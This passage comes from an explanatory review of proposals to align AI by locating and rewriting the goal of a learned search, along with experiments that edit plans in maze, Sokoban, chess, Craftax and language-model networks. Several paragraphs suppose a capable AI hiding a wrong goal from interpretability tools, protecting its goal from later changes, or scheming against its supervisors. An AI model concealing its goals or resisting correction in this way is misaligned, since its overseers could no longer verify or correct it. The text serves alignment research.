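4. Write that concept into the search's goal slot, the place from which the search reads what it is planning for.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as training goes on.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze agent that learned to go to red objects when its designers wanted it to reach doors. To give this agent a new target, researchers would find the search that plans its route and see that the slot for its goal contains "red object". They would then find the agent's concept of a door and put that in the slot instead. The agent would then plan routes to doors with all the skill it had before.

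Wentworth expects the details to be messier. The network may have no single concept that matches the target, so researchers might have to build one from the concepts it does have. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He would also start editing when the search is only partly formed, so that the network doesn't become capable while it still has the wrong goal.

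If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, because people would set the goal the system actually pursues. Outer alignment would remain a problem, since somebody would still have to choose the target. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He would prefer a target that lets people correct mistakes.

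*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that training produces a general search with a replaceable goal and that the network forms a concept close to the human one. Wentworth has reasons for both assumptions, but critics have challenged them.

### Why training might produce a general search

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines a general search as any process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan that achieves it. For example, someone planning a trip to the supermarket first looks for a gap in their calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. Many readers had instead taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones, which is far too slow for hard problems.

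Computer scientists call this problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a heuristic, a rough guide to where to look first. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the goal is a straight line. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use the length of that line as its heuristic. It explores the square n that has the lowest value of

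f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the path to n so far and h(n) is the estimated distance from n to the goal. Given a new destination, A* can calculate new straight-line distances without any further learning.

Wentworth adds that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps someone with little free time to check the calendar first when planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout.

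Wentworth has two main reasons to expect training to produce such a search. First, a single general search takes fewer parameters than a separate policy for every task. This leaves more parameters free to vary without affecting performance, so more settings of the weights implement the search, and training is more likely to find one of them. Second, a search works better if it can call itself on parts of a problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan the drive to Sacramento, but only if it accepts any destination as its goal. Wentworth also accepted a further reason from a commenter, that agents in the real world keep meeting problems they cannot have memorised.

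Ivan Vendrov had previously argued that training doesn't select for an inner search. Wentworth's post made him considerably more inclined to expect something like A*, because it showed that general methods for producing heuristics exist. But he still rejected the argument about parameters. In his view, training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. If most of a large network's parameters were free to vary, developers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas he thought performance fell sharply beyond a factor of about two. (Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and simple programs might be related after all.)

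Vendrov also pointed out that a search can call itself repeatedly only in a network that can loop, and that a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning can loop, because it reads its own output. But part of the search is then in the text, and an edit to the weights might not affect that part.

### Why a network might share human concepts

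According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of minds that learn about the same world will come to use similar concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes these concepts as fairly simple summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction.

Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. An observer who starts with even slightly imperfect measurements soon can't predict anything useful beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a human physicist, so both have reason to use a concept like temperature.

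He also argues from biology. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he recalls that he once saw no reason to expect people to understand evolved systems, until a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon changed his mind. Mutations can easily make almost any gene regulator control any other, but the networks that evolve are far from random, and people can understand much of their structure. Wentworth thinks researchers made a similar discovery about neural networks, which most of them had assumed were impossible to understand.

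The gas example gives good reason to think that some concepts are natural, but temperature is very different from what a user intends. A commenter on the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and so be natural for people but not for an AI. But a language model has to predict text in which people constantly use these concepts, so it probably learns some version of them. Retargeting depends on whether that version is good enough to serve as a goal.

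Researchers would also have to find the concept inside the network. Wentworth complains that they tend to pick a type of unit that is easy to measure, such as neurons or directions in the network's activations, and assume that each unit stands for one concept. When a unit responds to several unrelated things, he takes this as a sign that they picked the wrong type of unit, not that the network is hopelessly complicated.

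At the end of 2025, retargeting was still his median plan for alignment. His group had results on which information a natural concept must carry, but he described how networks represent that information as a wide-open question, so nobody has a dependable method for step 3. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) gave formal proofs of several of his earlier results, but also criticised the agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment.

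### The exchange with Shah

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but that he preferred more elaborate schemes, such as debate, in which two AIs argue against each other. These schemes don't require the network to contain a retargetable search, which he thought it probably wouldn't. They can also benefit from weak interpretability tools. If the tools reveal only which neurons are active, one AI in a debate can still point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because no one can edit the goal slot without first finding it. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these points.

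Shah thought general search was a very specific guess about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. He also thought training would favour methods that need less computation, since a network that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its success would depend mostly on generating good candidates. Suppose the maze agent's plan generator learned to propose routes to red objects, and only one proposal in 10,000 leads to a door. If the agent compares ten proposals, there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that any of them leads to a door, whatever target is in the goal slot.

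Wentworth replied that A* doesn't work by comparing complete plans. Shah answered that A* uses the goal in its heuristic as well as in its test for success, so researchers would have to change both, and he expected the heuristics of a powerful system to be highly specialised. Wentworth thought relaxation would solve this by producing a new heuristic for each new goal. Both could be right, because a network may contain some specialised heuristics and some produced by relaxation. The table shows what would happen to different parts of the maze agent.

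| Part | Example | Effect of changing the goal from red objects to doors |
|---|---|---|
| Test for success | stop at a red object | changes with the goal slot |
| Heuristic calculated from the goal | straight-line distance to the goal | adjusts automatically |
| Heuristic about the surroundings | avoid narrow passages | still useful |
| Stored solution | route from the entrance to the main hall | still useful if the new route crosses the hall |
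| Heuristic learned for the old goal | follow reddish light on the walls | leads the search away from blue doors |
| Plan generator trained on the old goal | propose routes to red objects | may never propose a route to a door |

A search can become much less effective without its heuristic. For example, ten junctions with three exits each give 59,049 possible routes. If only one reaches the goal, an agent with a heuristic that always picks the right exit finds it on the first attempt. Without the heuristic, an agent with time to try 1,000 routes would find it less than 2 percent of the time.

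Another commenter made this point with Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run. But Stockfish's evaluation, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win, would be a poor guide, and its tables of solved endings would be useless. The commenter thought this would take far more than a small edit, because finding equally good heuristics for keeping pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

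Wentworth agreed that specialised methods are much faster for most tasks, but said that specialised systems would not be general AI, which he expects to pose most of the catastrophic risk. Another participant thought that retargeted systems would be less efficient at their new goal but still good enough. The Stockfish commenter feared that even moderate competition from unedited systems would make the loss of efficiency matter. The chess example seems convincing for a system trained on one goal, but less so for a network trained on thousands of tasks, because many of the network's heuristics have to work for more than one task.

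It turned out that Shah had pictured a network that was itself one large search with a fixed goal, while Wentworth had pictured a network that uses a search routine on one subproblem after another. Shah asked how retargeting would work in Wentworth's network, since some other part of it must be choosing the subproblems. Wentworth answered that researchers should edit only the "outermost call", the search for the system's overall goal, and let it set subgoals as before. If the maze agent needs a key to open the door, for example, it must be able to search for the key, and changing the target of that inner search to "door" would leave it stuck at a locked door.

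Shah agreed that a trained network could have this structure, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

They also disagreed about whether one could retarget an adult human, given complete access to their brain. Shah expected that it wouldn't work. Wentworth thought it basically would, because people already take on all sorts of tasks that others give them, though he expected the result to be quite unlike a normal person, since most people act out of habit most of the time.

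A later critic suggested that it might be possible to make someone care about a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but not for the rest of their life, because their habits, principles and other motives would return. Another researcher replied that people can imagine having quite different goals and plan for those nearly as well as for their own. This is some evidence that planning can be separated from goals over short periods, but retargeting a powerful AI would have to last much longer.

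### Concepts that change and goals that hide

A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. If every door in training was red, the maze agent may have a single concept that covers both doors and red objects. Researchers would then find no separate concept of a door in step 3. They could write the combined concept into the goal slot, and the agent would behave well at first. But when it later learns to tell doors from red objects, the slot could end up pointing to either.

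This is the pointer problem. People face a version of it when they try to answer an old question in modern terms. Someone in the 18th century wondering whether to eat meat might have asked if animals have souls. A modern reader who thinks the capacity to suffer is what matters has to decide whether the question was really about suffering. An AI with a concept such as "what the user intends" in its goal slot would have to make similar decisions as it learned more, and several answers could fit the original concept equally well.

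Repeating the edit during training would help. Developers could also include the target in the training reward, which would reward the network for learning a more precise concept of it. But this would require a good specification of the target outside the network, and training on a poor one could make matters worse. The method would also lose some of its appeal, because developers use the network's own concept largely to avoid writing a definition.

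Wentworth's claim to eliminate inner alignment also assumes that nothing can fool the interpretability tools. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide that goal from people who were about to replace it. One suggestion is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that researchers see a goal before the system can conceal it. This would probably be very expensive. Early editing might have a lasting benefit, because a capable system with the right goal would try to protect that goal from later changes, but a system with a slightly wrong goal would do the same.

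### Byrnes's version for systems with a value component

Steven Byrnes commented that retargeting doesn't require training to produce a search by chance. Programmers could build the search themselves, as in LeCun's planner and other systems that use reinforcement learning with a world model. Such a system has a component that assigns a value to the things its world model represents. Researchers would look for a concept in the world model and set its value by hand to high, low or neutral.

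This makes step 2 much easier, because the programmers know where the value component is. They still have to find the right concept, and Byrnes lists several other open problems. Nobody knows exactly which values to attach to which concepts. Concepts can stop making sense in unusual situations, and an AI that invents new plans will create such situations itself. A young system may not have learned the necessary concepts yet, so developers would have to keep it somewhere safe until it had. It may also be especially hard to identify the AI's own intentions. Researchers can find its concept of a door by showing it doors and seeing what becomes active, but they can't show it a picture of its own intention.

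A designer would also have to stop later training from overwriting the values set by hand. In LeCun's design, for instance, experience keeps changing the critic.

### The four checks on a retargeted search

A network would pass the location check if researchers could find its goal slot, but they currently aren't sure what to look for. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that people can recognise textbook search algorithms, but that many more are possible and nobody understands well which algorithms networks learn. A reviewer who finds no goal slot therefore can't conclude that the network has no goal.

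Finding the slot would be valuable even if editing it failed. Developers who saw "red object" in the slot could stop training, change the mazes and start again. For goal verification, the main benefit is being able to read the slot, which doesn't require heuristics for the old goal to suit a new one.

To check what the concept in the slot means, a reviewer would need to test it on cases where features that appeared together in training appear separately. For the maze agent, these are doors that aren't red and red objects that aren't doors. If the concept becomes active for every door and nothing else, it has the right meaning in those cases. Because of the pointer problem, the reviewer would have to repeat the test as the network learns.

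To test whether the slot controls the agent's behaviour, a reviewer could change it and see whether the behaviour follows. This would show that the slot affects behaviour, but not that it is the only influence. The agent could still have habits that bypass the search, a second search elsewhere, or a larger goal that this search serves. Deep Blue's designers could list every route that bypassed its evaluation function, but researchers studying a trained network would need some guarantee that no important planning happens outside the parts they have identified.

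In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that a search can use an approximate goal as long as the approximation holds everywhere. Suppose the network's concept scores every possible outcome to within ε of its true value. The search picks the highest-scoring outcome, which may be overrated by up to ε, while the best outcome may be underrated by up to ε, so the choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. With errors of at most 1 point on a scale of 100, the search loses at most 2 points.

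The difficulty is that the concept has to be right everywhere, because a strong search will tend to find the situations where it is badly wrong, as with a learned cost. Wentworth thinks that some concepts have definitions robust enough to withstand such a search. For example, if an engineer makes sure only that a device's radio leakage has zero correlation with its internal signals, an attacker may still extract information with more complicated statistics. Zero mutual information is a stronger condition, under which no analysis of the leakage can reveal anything about the signals. He hopes for definitions this robust for the concepts that alignment needs, but "what the user intends" does not have one yet.

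### Changing the prompt or the evaluator

The debate resumed after OpenAI introduced its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. One participant argued that these systems would get much of their ability from generating many lines of reasoning and keeping the good ones. People could then easily retarget the search by changing the prompt or the evaluator that scores the results.

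Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget in this way, and noted that a new prompt does the same for any chatbot. But he saw a big difference between a system that gets better results by thinking longer and one that contains an explicit goal that people could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AIs to transform society would contain such a goal, and was unsure about superintelligence built much later.

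Shah said that if changing the prompt or the evaluator still worked on superintelligent systems, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, meaning that AIs had not started scheming against people or exploiting systematic mistakes in their supervision. He considers this plausible, but when he discusses plans such as retargeting, he assumes there is a problem to solve.

A prompt is easy to read and change, but it may set only a subgoal. One model might follow a prompt because its overall goal is to do what the user asks, and another because following instructions currently serves a different goal. Both would carry out ordinary requests the same way. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to find each model's overall goal, which a new prompt may leave unchanged.

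## Experiments on changing goals inside trained networks

A prompt may change only a subgoal, so a reviewer who wants to know a system's overall goal has to look inside it. Researchers have looked inside small game-playing networks and, more recently, language models, and in several of them have found plans and changed them. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a learned search would require replacing the goal that the plans serve, and the evidence that anyone can do this is much weaker.

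### Probes and interventions

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train, without changing the network, to read something from these numbers, such as which way a box will move next. The probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. Given the activations g, it computes the score w_k · g for every answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

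An accurate probe can still be misleading, because it may compute the answer from information about the input that any network would pass along. To rule this out, researchers train a second probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network, and check that it does worse. The network may also contain information that it never uses, and only an intervention can test for that. Researchers change the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They can set activations to zero, replace them with activations from another run (activation patching), or push them in a chosen direction (steering).

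Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, steered with the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, the new activations are

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (2, 1), and the probe's weights are p = (3, 4). The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The formula raises it to 30 by adding 0.8 times p to h, which gives h′ = (4.4, 4.2). The edit has no effect if α is too low, and the agent starts to act at random if it is too high.

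### A maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent that goes to red objects instead of doors, except that the real network had learned both targets. In about 5,200 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was close in a straight line, even after controlling for path length.

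About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues saw high values at the position of the cheese in 11 of these channels. Without retraining the network, they then set a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations across all 128, to a high value at a position with no cheese, and the agent often went there.

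To test whether the 11 channels carried the position of the cheese, researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the agent's preferred move at the point of choice in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap still changed the move in 11 percent, so the channels also affect behaviour in some other way.

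The researchers had only partial control. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was hardest to steer away from its usual route to the corner. They measured this by the average probability per step that the agent would follow the direct route to a given square. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so other parts of the network must track cheese too, and a reviewer who had found only the 11 channels would have missed them.

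These edits changed where the network represented the cheese, and the agent responded much as it would have to cheese in that place. To retarget the agent in Wentworth's sense, an edit would have to replace "cheese" with a different kind of thing, such as a key. Mini and colleagues came a little closer in another experiment. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then largely ignored the cheese, though adding the difference didn't make it seek cheese more. The subtraction weakened one of the two goals the network had learned but did not give it a new one. It is also unclear whether this network plans at all, since two competing attractions would explain most of what it did.

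### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning helps because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network called DRC that plays this game well. It runs the same layers several times before each move, and the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has only about 1.3 million weights. DRC's designers gave it no world model or search procedure, so if it has either, it must have learned it in training.

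Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The researchers drew the predictions on the board and found that they formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plan became more accurate.

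The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They made 200 levels for walking routes and another 200 for box routes, each with a short route the agent would normally take and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent took the long route and solved the level.

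| Edit | Success when editing layer 1, 2, 3 | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network uses the plan that the probes decode. It is also a clear case of changing a plan without changing the goal, since the agent still put every box on a target.

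The levels were simple and made for the purpose. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. The table gives each probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect probe would score 100. The average column shows how often an edit had the intended effect on the agent's action. The best-case column counts a success if at least one of the alternatives worked.

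| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Editing the network's representation of the next target, the closest thing to a goal in this table, hardly ever worked. Editing its representation of the next box hardly ever worked either, although the probe for the next box was fairly accurate. A reviewer who relied on probes alone might have concluded that the network chooses its moves by looking up the next box and target.

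Edits to a box's direction often failed when they would have pushed the box somewhere it would get stuck. If the researchers forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually made a better plan and followed that. Some part of the network keeps selecting plans that solve the level, and these edits don't change it. Dictating every push wouldn't get around this, because if each edit had an independent 49 percent chance of working, ten in a row would all work less than one time in a thousand.

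### How the Sokoban network makes its plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box (or the agent) on that square will move right. When the researchers repeatedly cleared what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent. It dropped by 10.5 percent when they cleared the other 37 channels and by 41.3 percent when they cleared 37 randomly chosen plan channels, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

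Direct edits to these channels also worked better than edits based on probes, raising the success rate for the agent's own movement from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gain for box movement was small, from 82.5 to 86.3 percent.

The network builds a plan by marking squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Learned filters then extend each mark one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and tend to continue straight unless something is in the way. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing it and leaving room for another route. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

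The 2025 paper says its findings settle whether learned optimisers that act as agents exist. It argues that the numbers in the plan channels work like a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network uses them to choose between routes. But they do not match the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, while the numbers are no lower for longer paths. The agent prefers short routes because a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing paths. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

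This is discouraging for anyone looking for a goal slot. The agent's preference for short routes affects its behavior, but it results from the speed at which paths grow and isn't stored as a number in the network. The aim of getting boxes onto targets similarly seems to lie mostly in the filters that start paths at target squares. Every level in training had that aim, so nothing in training favored storing it in a form that could change.

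The network is a learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense only if it has both a search and an explicit objective. The competition between routes is fairly good evidence of search. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing plans. The later work weakens that conclusion. It is more doubtful that the numbers in the plan channels amount to an explicit objective.

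### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a harder game, chess, and a much larger network, a Leela Chess Zero model with 109 million weights. They used only the part that proposes moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move that completes or continues the attack.

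The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, chosen to alter the strong network's move but hardly affect the weaker one's. They then patched a single square by copying its activations from the changed position into the original run. Patching the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. A probe could also identify that square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

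This shows that the network takes a future move into account, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

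Look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigated why Leela's final layer overrides some winning moves in favour of safer ones. They collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened, repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them, and found that the look-ahead was working normally.

The nearest thing this network has to a readable objective is its second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. A reviewer who assumed that this output controlled the moves would have mispredicted the network's choices. The training objective doesn't explain these errors, because when the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training examples, it put an average of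 93 percent of its weight on the correct move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to play cautiously in general, which suits most positions but not these. They found the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way just before the override. This recovered 71.7 percent of the overridden puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed, and failed 129 that the original had solved. The edit changed the network's style of play, with some side effects, but didn't give it a new aim.

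For the control check, a reviewer therefore has to find and understand the search, and also follow everything between it and the final output. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar results in language models, where false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user can override a correct answer present in the middle layers.

### An attempt to retarget an agent with many tasks

The Sokoban and chess networks each have a single aim, so they are not the best places to look for a goal that can be swapped. *Searching for Goals*, an online account of experiments inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes a more direct test. The agent in these experiments has about 5 million weights and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. It earns rewards for a long series of achievements that require it to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, so it might well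 keep a record of what it is currently trying to do.

The first attempt to find that record used probes. They predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but probes that saw only the game state were just as accurate, because the situation usually makes it clear what to do next. Without this comparison, the first probes' accuracy could easily have been mistaken for the discovery of a goal slot. Steering with their vectors also did not make the agent pursue other goals. These results don't rule out a goal slot, since the agent could represent its goals in a form that a linear probe can't read.

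The second attempt changed the weights. The researchers took a copy of the agent and trained it for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for example one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then moved only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the fully retrained copy.

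Strikingly few weights were enough, but the procedure is quite different from retargeting a search. The researchers located the weights by training on the new goal, which required a reward function for that goal. Much of the appeal of Wentworth's method is that it avoids this requirement. They also found separate weights for each goal, and no single place where any goal could be written. Most of the new goals were tasks that the agent had already learned to do as steps towards its usual rewards.

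*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. An agent can kill more cows by attacking more readily whenever it sees one. Better evidence of planning would be an edited agent that left useful resources behind to reach a distant herd, or made a weapon first because it would need one. The write-up suggests that agents based on language models may be easier to retarget, because their training text may have taught them goals of almost every kind. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

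### Planned rhymes in language models

Work on planning in language models has concentrated on the rhyme at the end of a couplet, which is much smaller than an agent's goal. A model could choose the rhyme early and write towards it, or choose it only when it reaches the last word. In an example from *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the first line ends in "fright" and the model's second line should end in a word such as "night".

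The paper distinguishes activations that are compatible with planning from sites that are causally active. Activations at a site are compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme from them unusually well. The site is causally active only if the output also moves substantially towards a different rhyme when researchers replace those activations with ones from a run heading for that rhyme. As with the next-target probe in Sokoban, a site could easily meet the first condition and fail the second.

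*What's the plan?* (2026) adds a test of whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. Researchers steer the model towards a new rhyme, delete the last word of the line it writes, and then have the model fill in that word without steering. If the model wrote the line to lead up to the new rhyme, the wording should make the model choose that rhyme more often than it otherwise would.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used a similar test on the Qwen-3 family of language models. In the versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But when the model finished those lines without further steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets the model had rhymed successfully, but the changed wording still did little to support the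 new rhyme. The models seem to hold a rhyme in advance without doing much to prepare for it.

These experiments show that people can find and change an intermediate target in networks thousands of times larger than the Sokoban one, but they don't show the same for a final goal. A model steered to a new rhyme still completes the couplet, as the prompt instructed. A reviewer can't learn from the edit why the model follows prompts, which someone would need to know before trusting it with a larger task.

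The explanations may also be narrow. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the explanations in Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the prompts examined, whereas their analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input. This is a serious limitation for goal verification, because the prompts that matter most may be ones nobody has tried.

### Support for the assumptions behind retargeting

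The table compares these results with the assumptions behind Wentworth's proposal.

| Network | What the edits changed | General search | Replaceable goal | Human-like concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | where the cheese seems to be, and how strongly it attracts the agent | no evidence | partial: positions only | yes, for cheese |
| Sokoban network | the route | search for one fixed goal | no evidence | yes, for directions of movement |
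| Chess network | caution in choosing moves | look-ahead, which other parts can override | no evidence | yes, for future moves |
| Craftax agent | which familiar task the agent favours | none found | partial: needs training for each goal | none found for goals |
| Language models | the planned rhyme | weak evidence of planning | intermediate targets only | yes, for rhymes |

The assumption about concepts has the most support, but cheese and rhymes are easy cases because researchers can produce as many examples as they like. None of the concepts studied is anything like "what the user intends". The Sokoban work shows that training can produce planning without anyone programming it, which was an open question when Wentworth made his proposal. But its planner is closely fitted to one task, as Shah expected. This doesn't refute Wentworth, because he expects general search in systems that face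 a wide range of problems, and most of these networks faced only one.

A convincing demonstration would need an agent that plans for many different goals. Researchers would have to write in a new goal using concepts they had found in the network, without training the agent on that goal. The goal should require steps that make sense only for that purpose, so that strengthening a reflex could not achieve it. For instance, the Craftax agent, if retargeted to build a bridge over a distant lake, should gather the materials before it sets out and skip achievements that used to earn it rewards. A single edit should also last, whereas the Sokoban agent went back to better plans as soon as the editing stopped. If something blocks the retargeted agent's first way to its new goal, it should find another. The researchers would then need to compare it with an agent trained for the new goal from the start,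 to measure how much ability it loses through the edit.

Verifying a goal requires a different test, which is easier in some ways because it involves only reading the goal. One team would train several agents whose goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary situations. A second team, which didn't know the goals, would inspect the networks and predict what each agent would do in situations where the goals conflict. In all the game experiments described here, the researchers knew what the network had been trained to do before they inspected it.

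## Whether these designs can compete with language-model agents

Checks on an AI's objective are useful in practice only if somebody builds systems that can pass them. Developers can already buy agents built on language models, and choosing one of the three designs instead has disadvantages. The design can be unable to do some jobs, take longer for each action, cost more to build and run, or require a wait before it works at all. Alignment researchers often call the total of these disadvantages an alignment tax. A design is competitive for a job if the people who need that job done would accept this tax.

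| Design | Capability | Speed | Money | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with written costs | short robot tasks only, so far | under a second to about a minute per plan | small models, but a large research bill | LeCun hopes for industrial use in 2027 |
| Gatekeeper with a specification | only what people can model and specify | one check per action, plus false alarms | mostly experts' time | ready for some software, probably years away for most physical systems |
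| Retargeted search | little lost if the network's heuristics suit the new goal | almost no slowdown | low to run | unknown, because the tools don't exist |

### What language-model agents can do

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

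In MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Ammann cites an estimate that human engineers would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. Nobody has tested a planner like LeCun's on a comparable task. Existing ones push blocks and move cups towards a goal shown in a picture, and they cannot yet do software or office work.

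A 50 percent success rate is a weak basis for unsupervised work. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. It would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and 99.9 percent of the time only on those under a minute and a half. Real failures don't follow such a simple rule, and people can often check the work and ask for another attempt. But where nobody can undo a mistake, the useful horizon is much shorter than the published one, so a slower design that people can check may be able to compete.

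### AMI Labs and its timetable

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models commercially. In March 2026, the company's *Official launch* announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. Observer calls this round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round ever raised by a European start-up. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had neither a product nor a research result under its own name.

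French Tech Journal (2026) singles out one paper published since, on a hierarchical version of JEPA, because all five authors, including LeCun and AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat, list AMI as their affiliation. The team's earlier papers mostly came from work at previous employers. Hierarchical planning is the largest part of LeCun's proposal that the robot planners lacked, so it is a sensible thing to work on. However, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May as showing that current models are still brittle.

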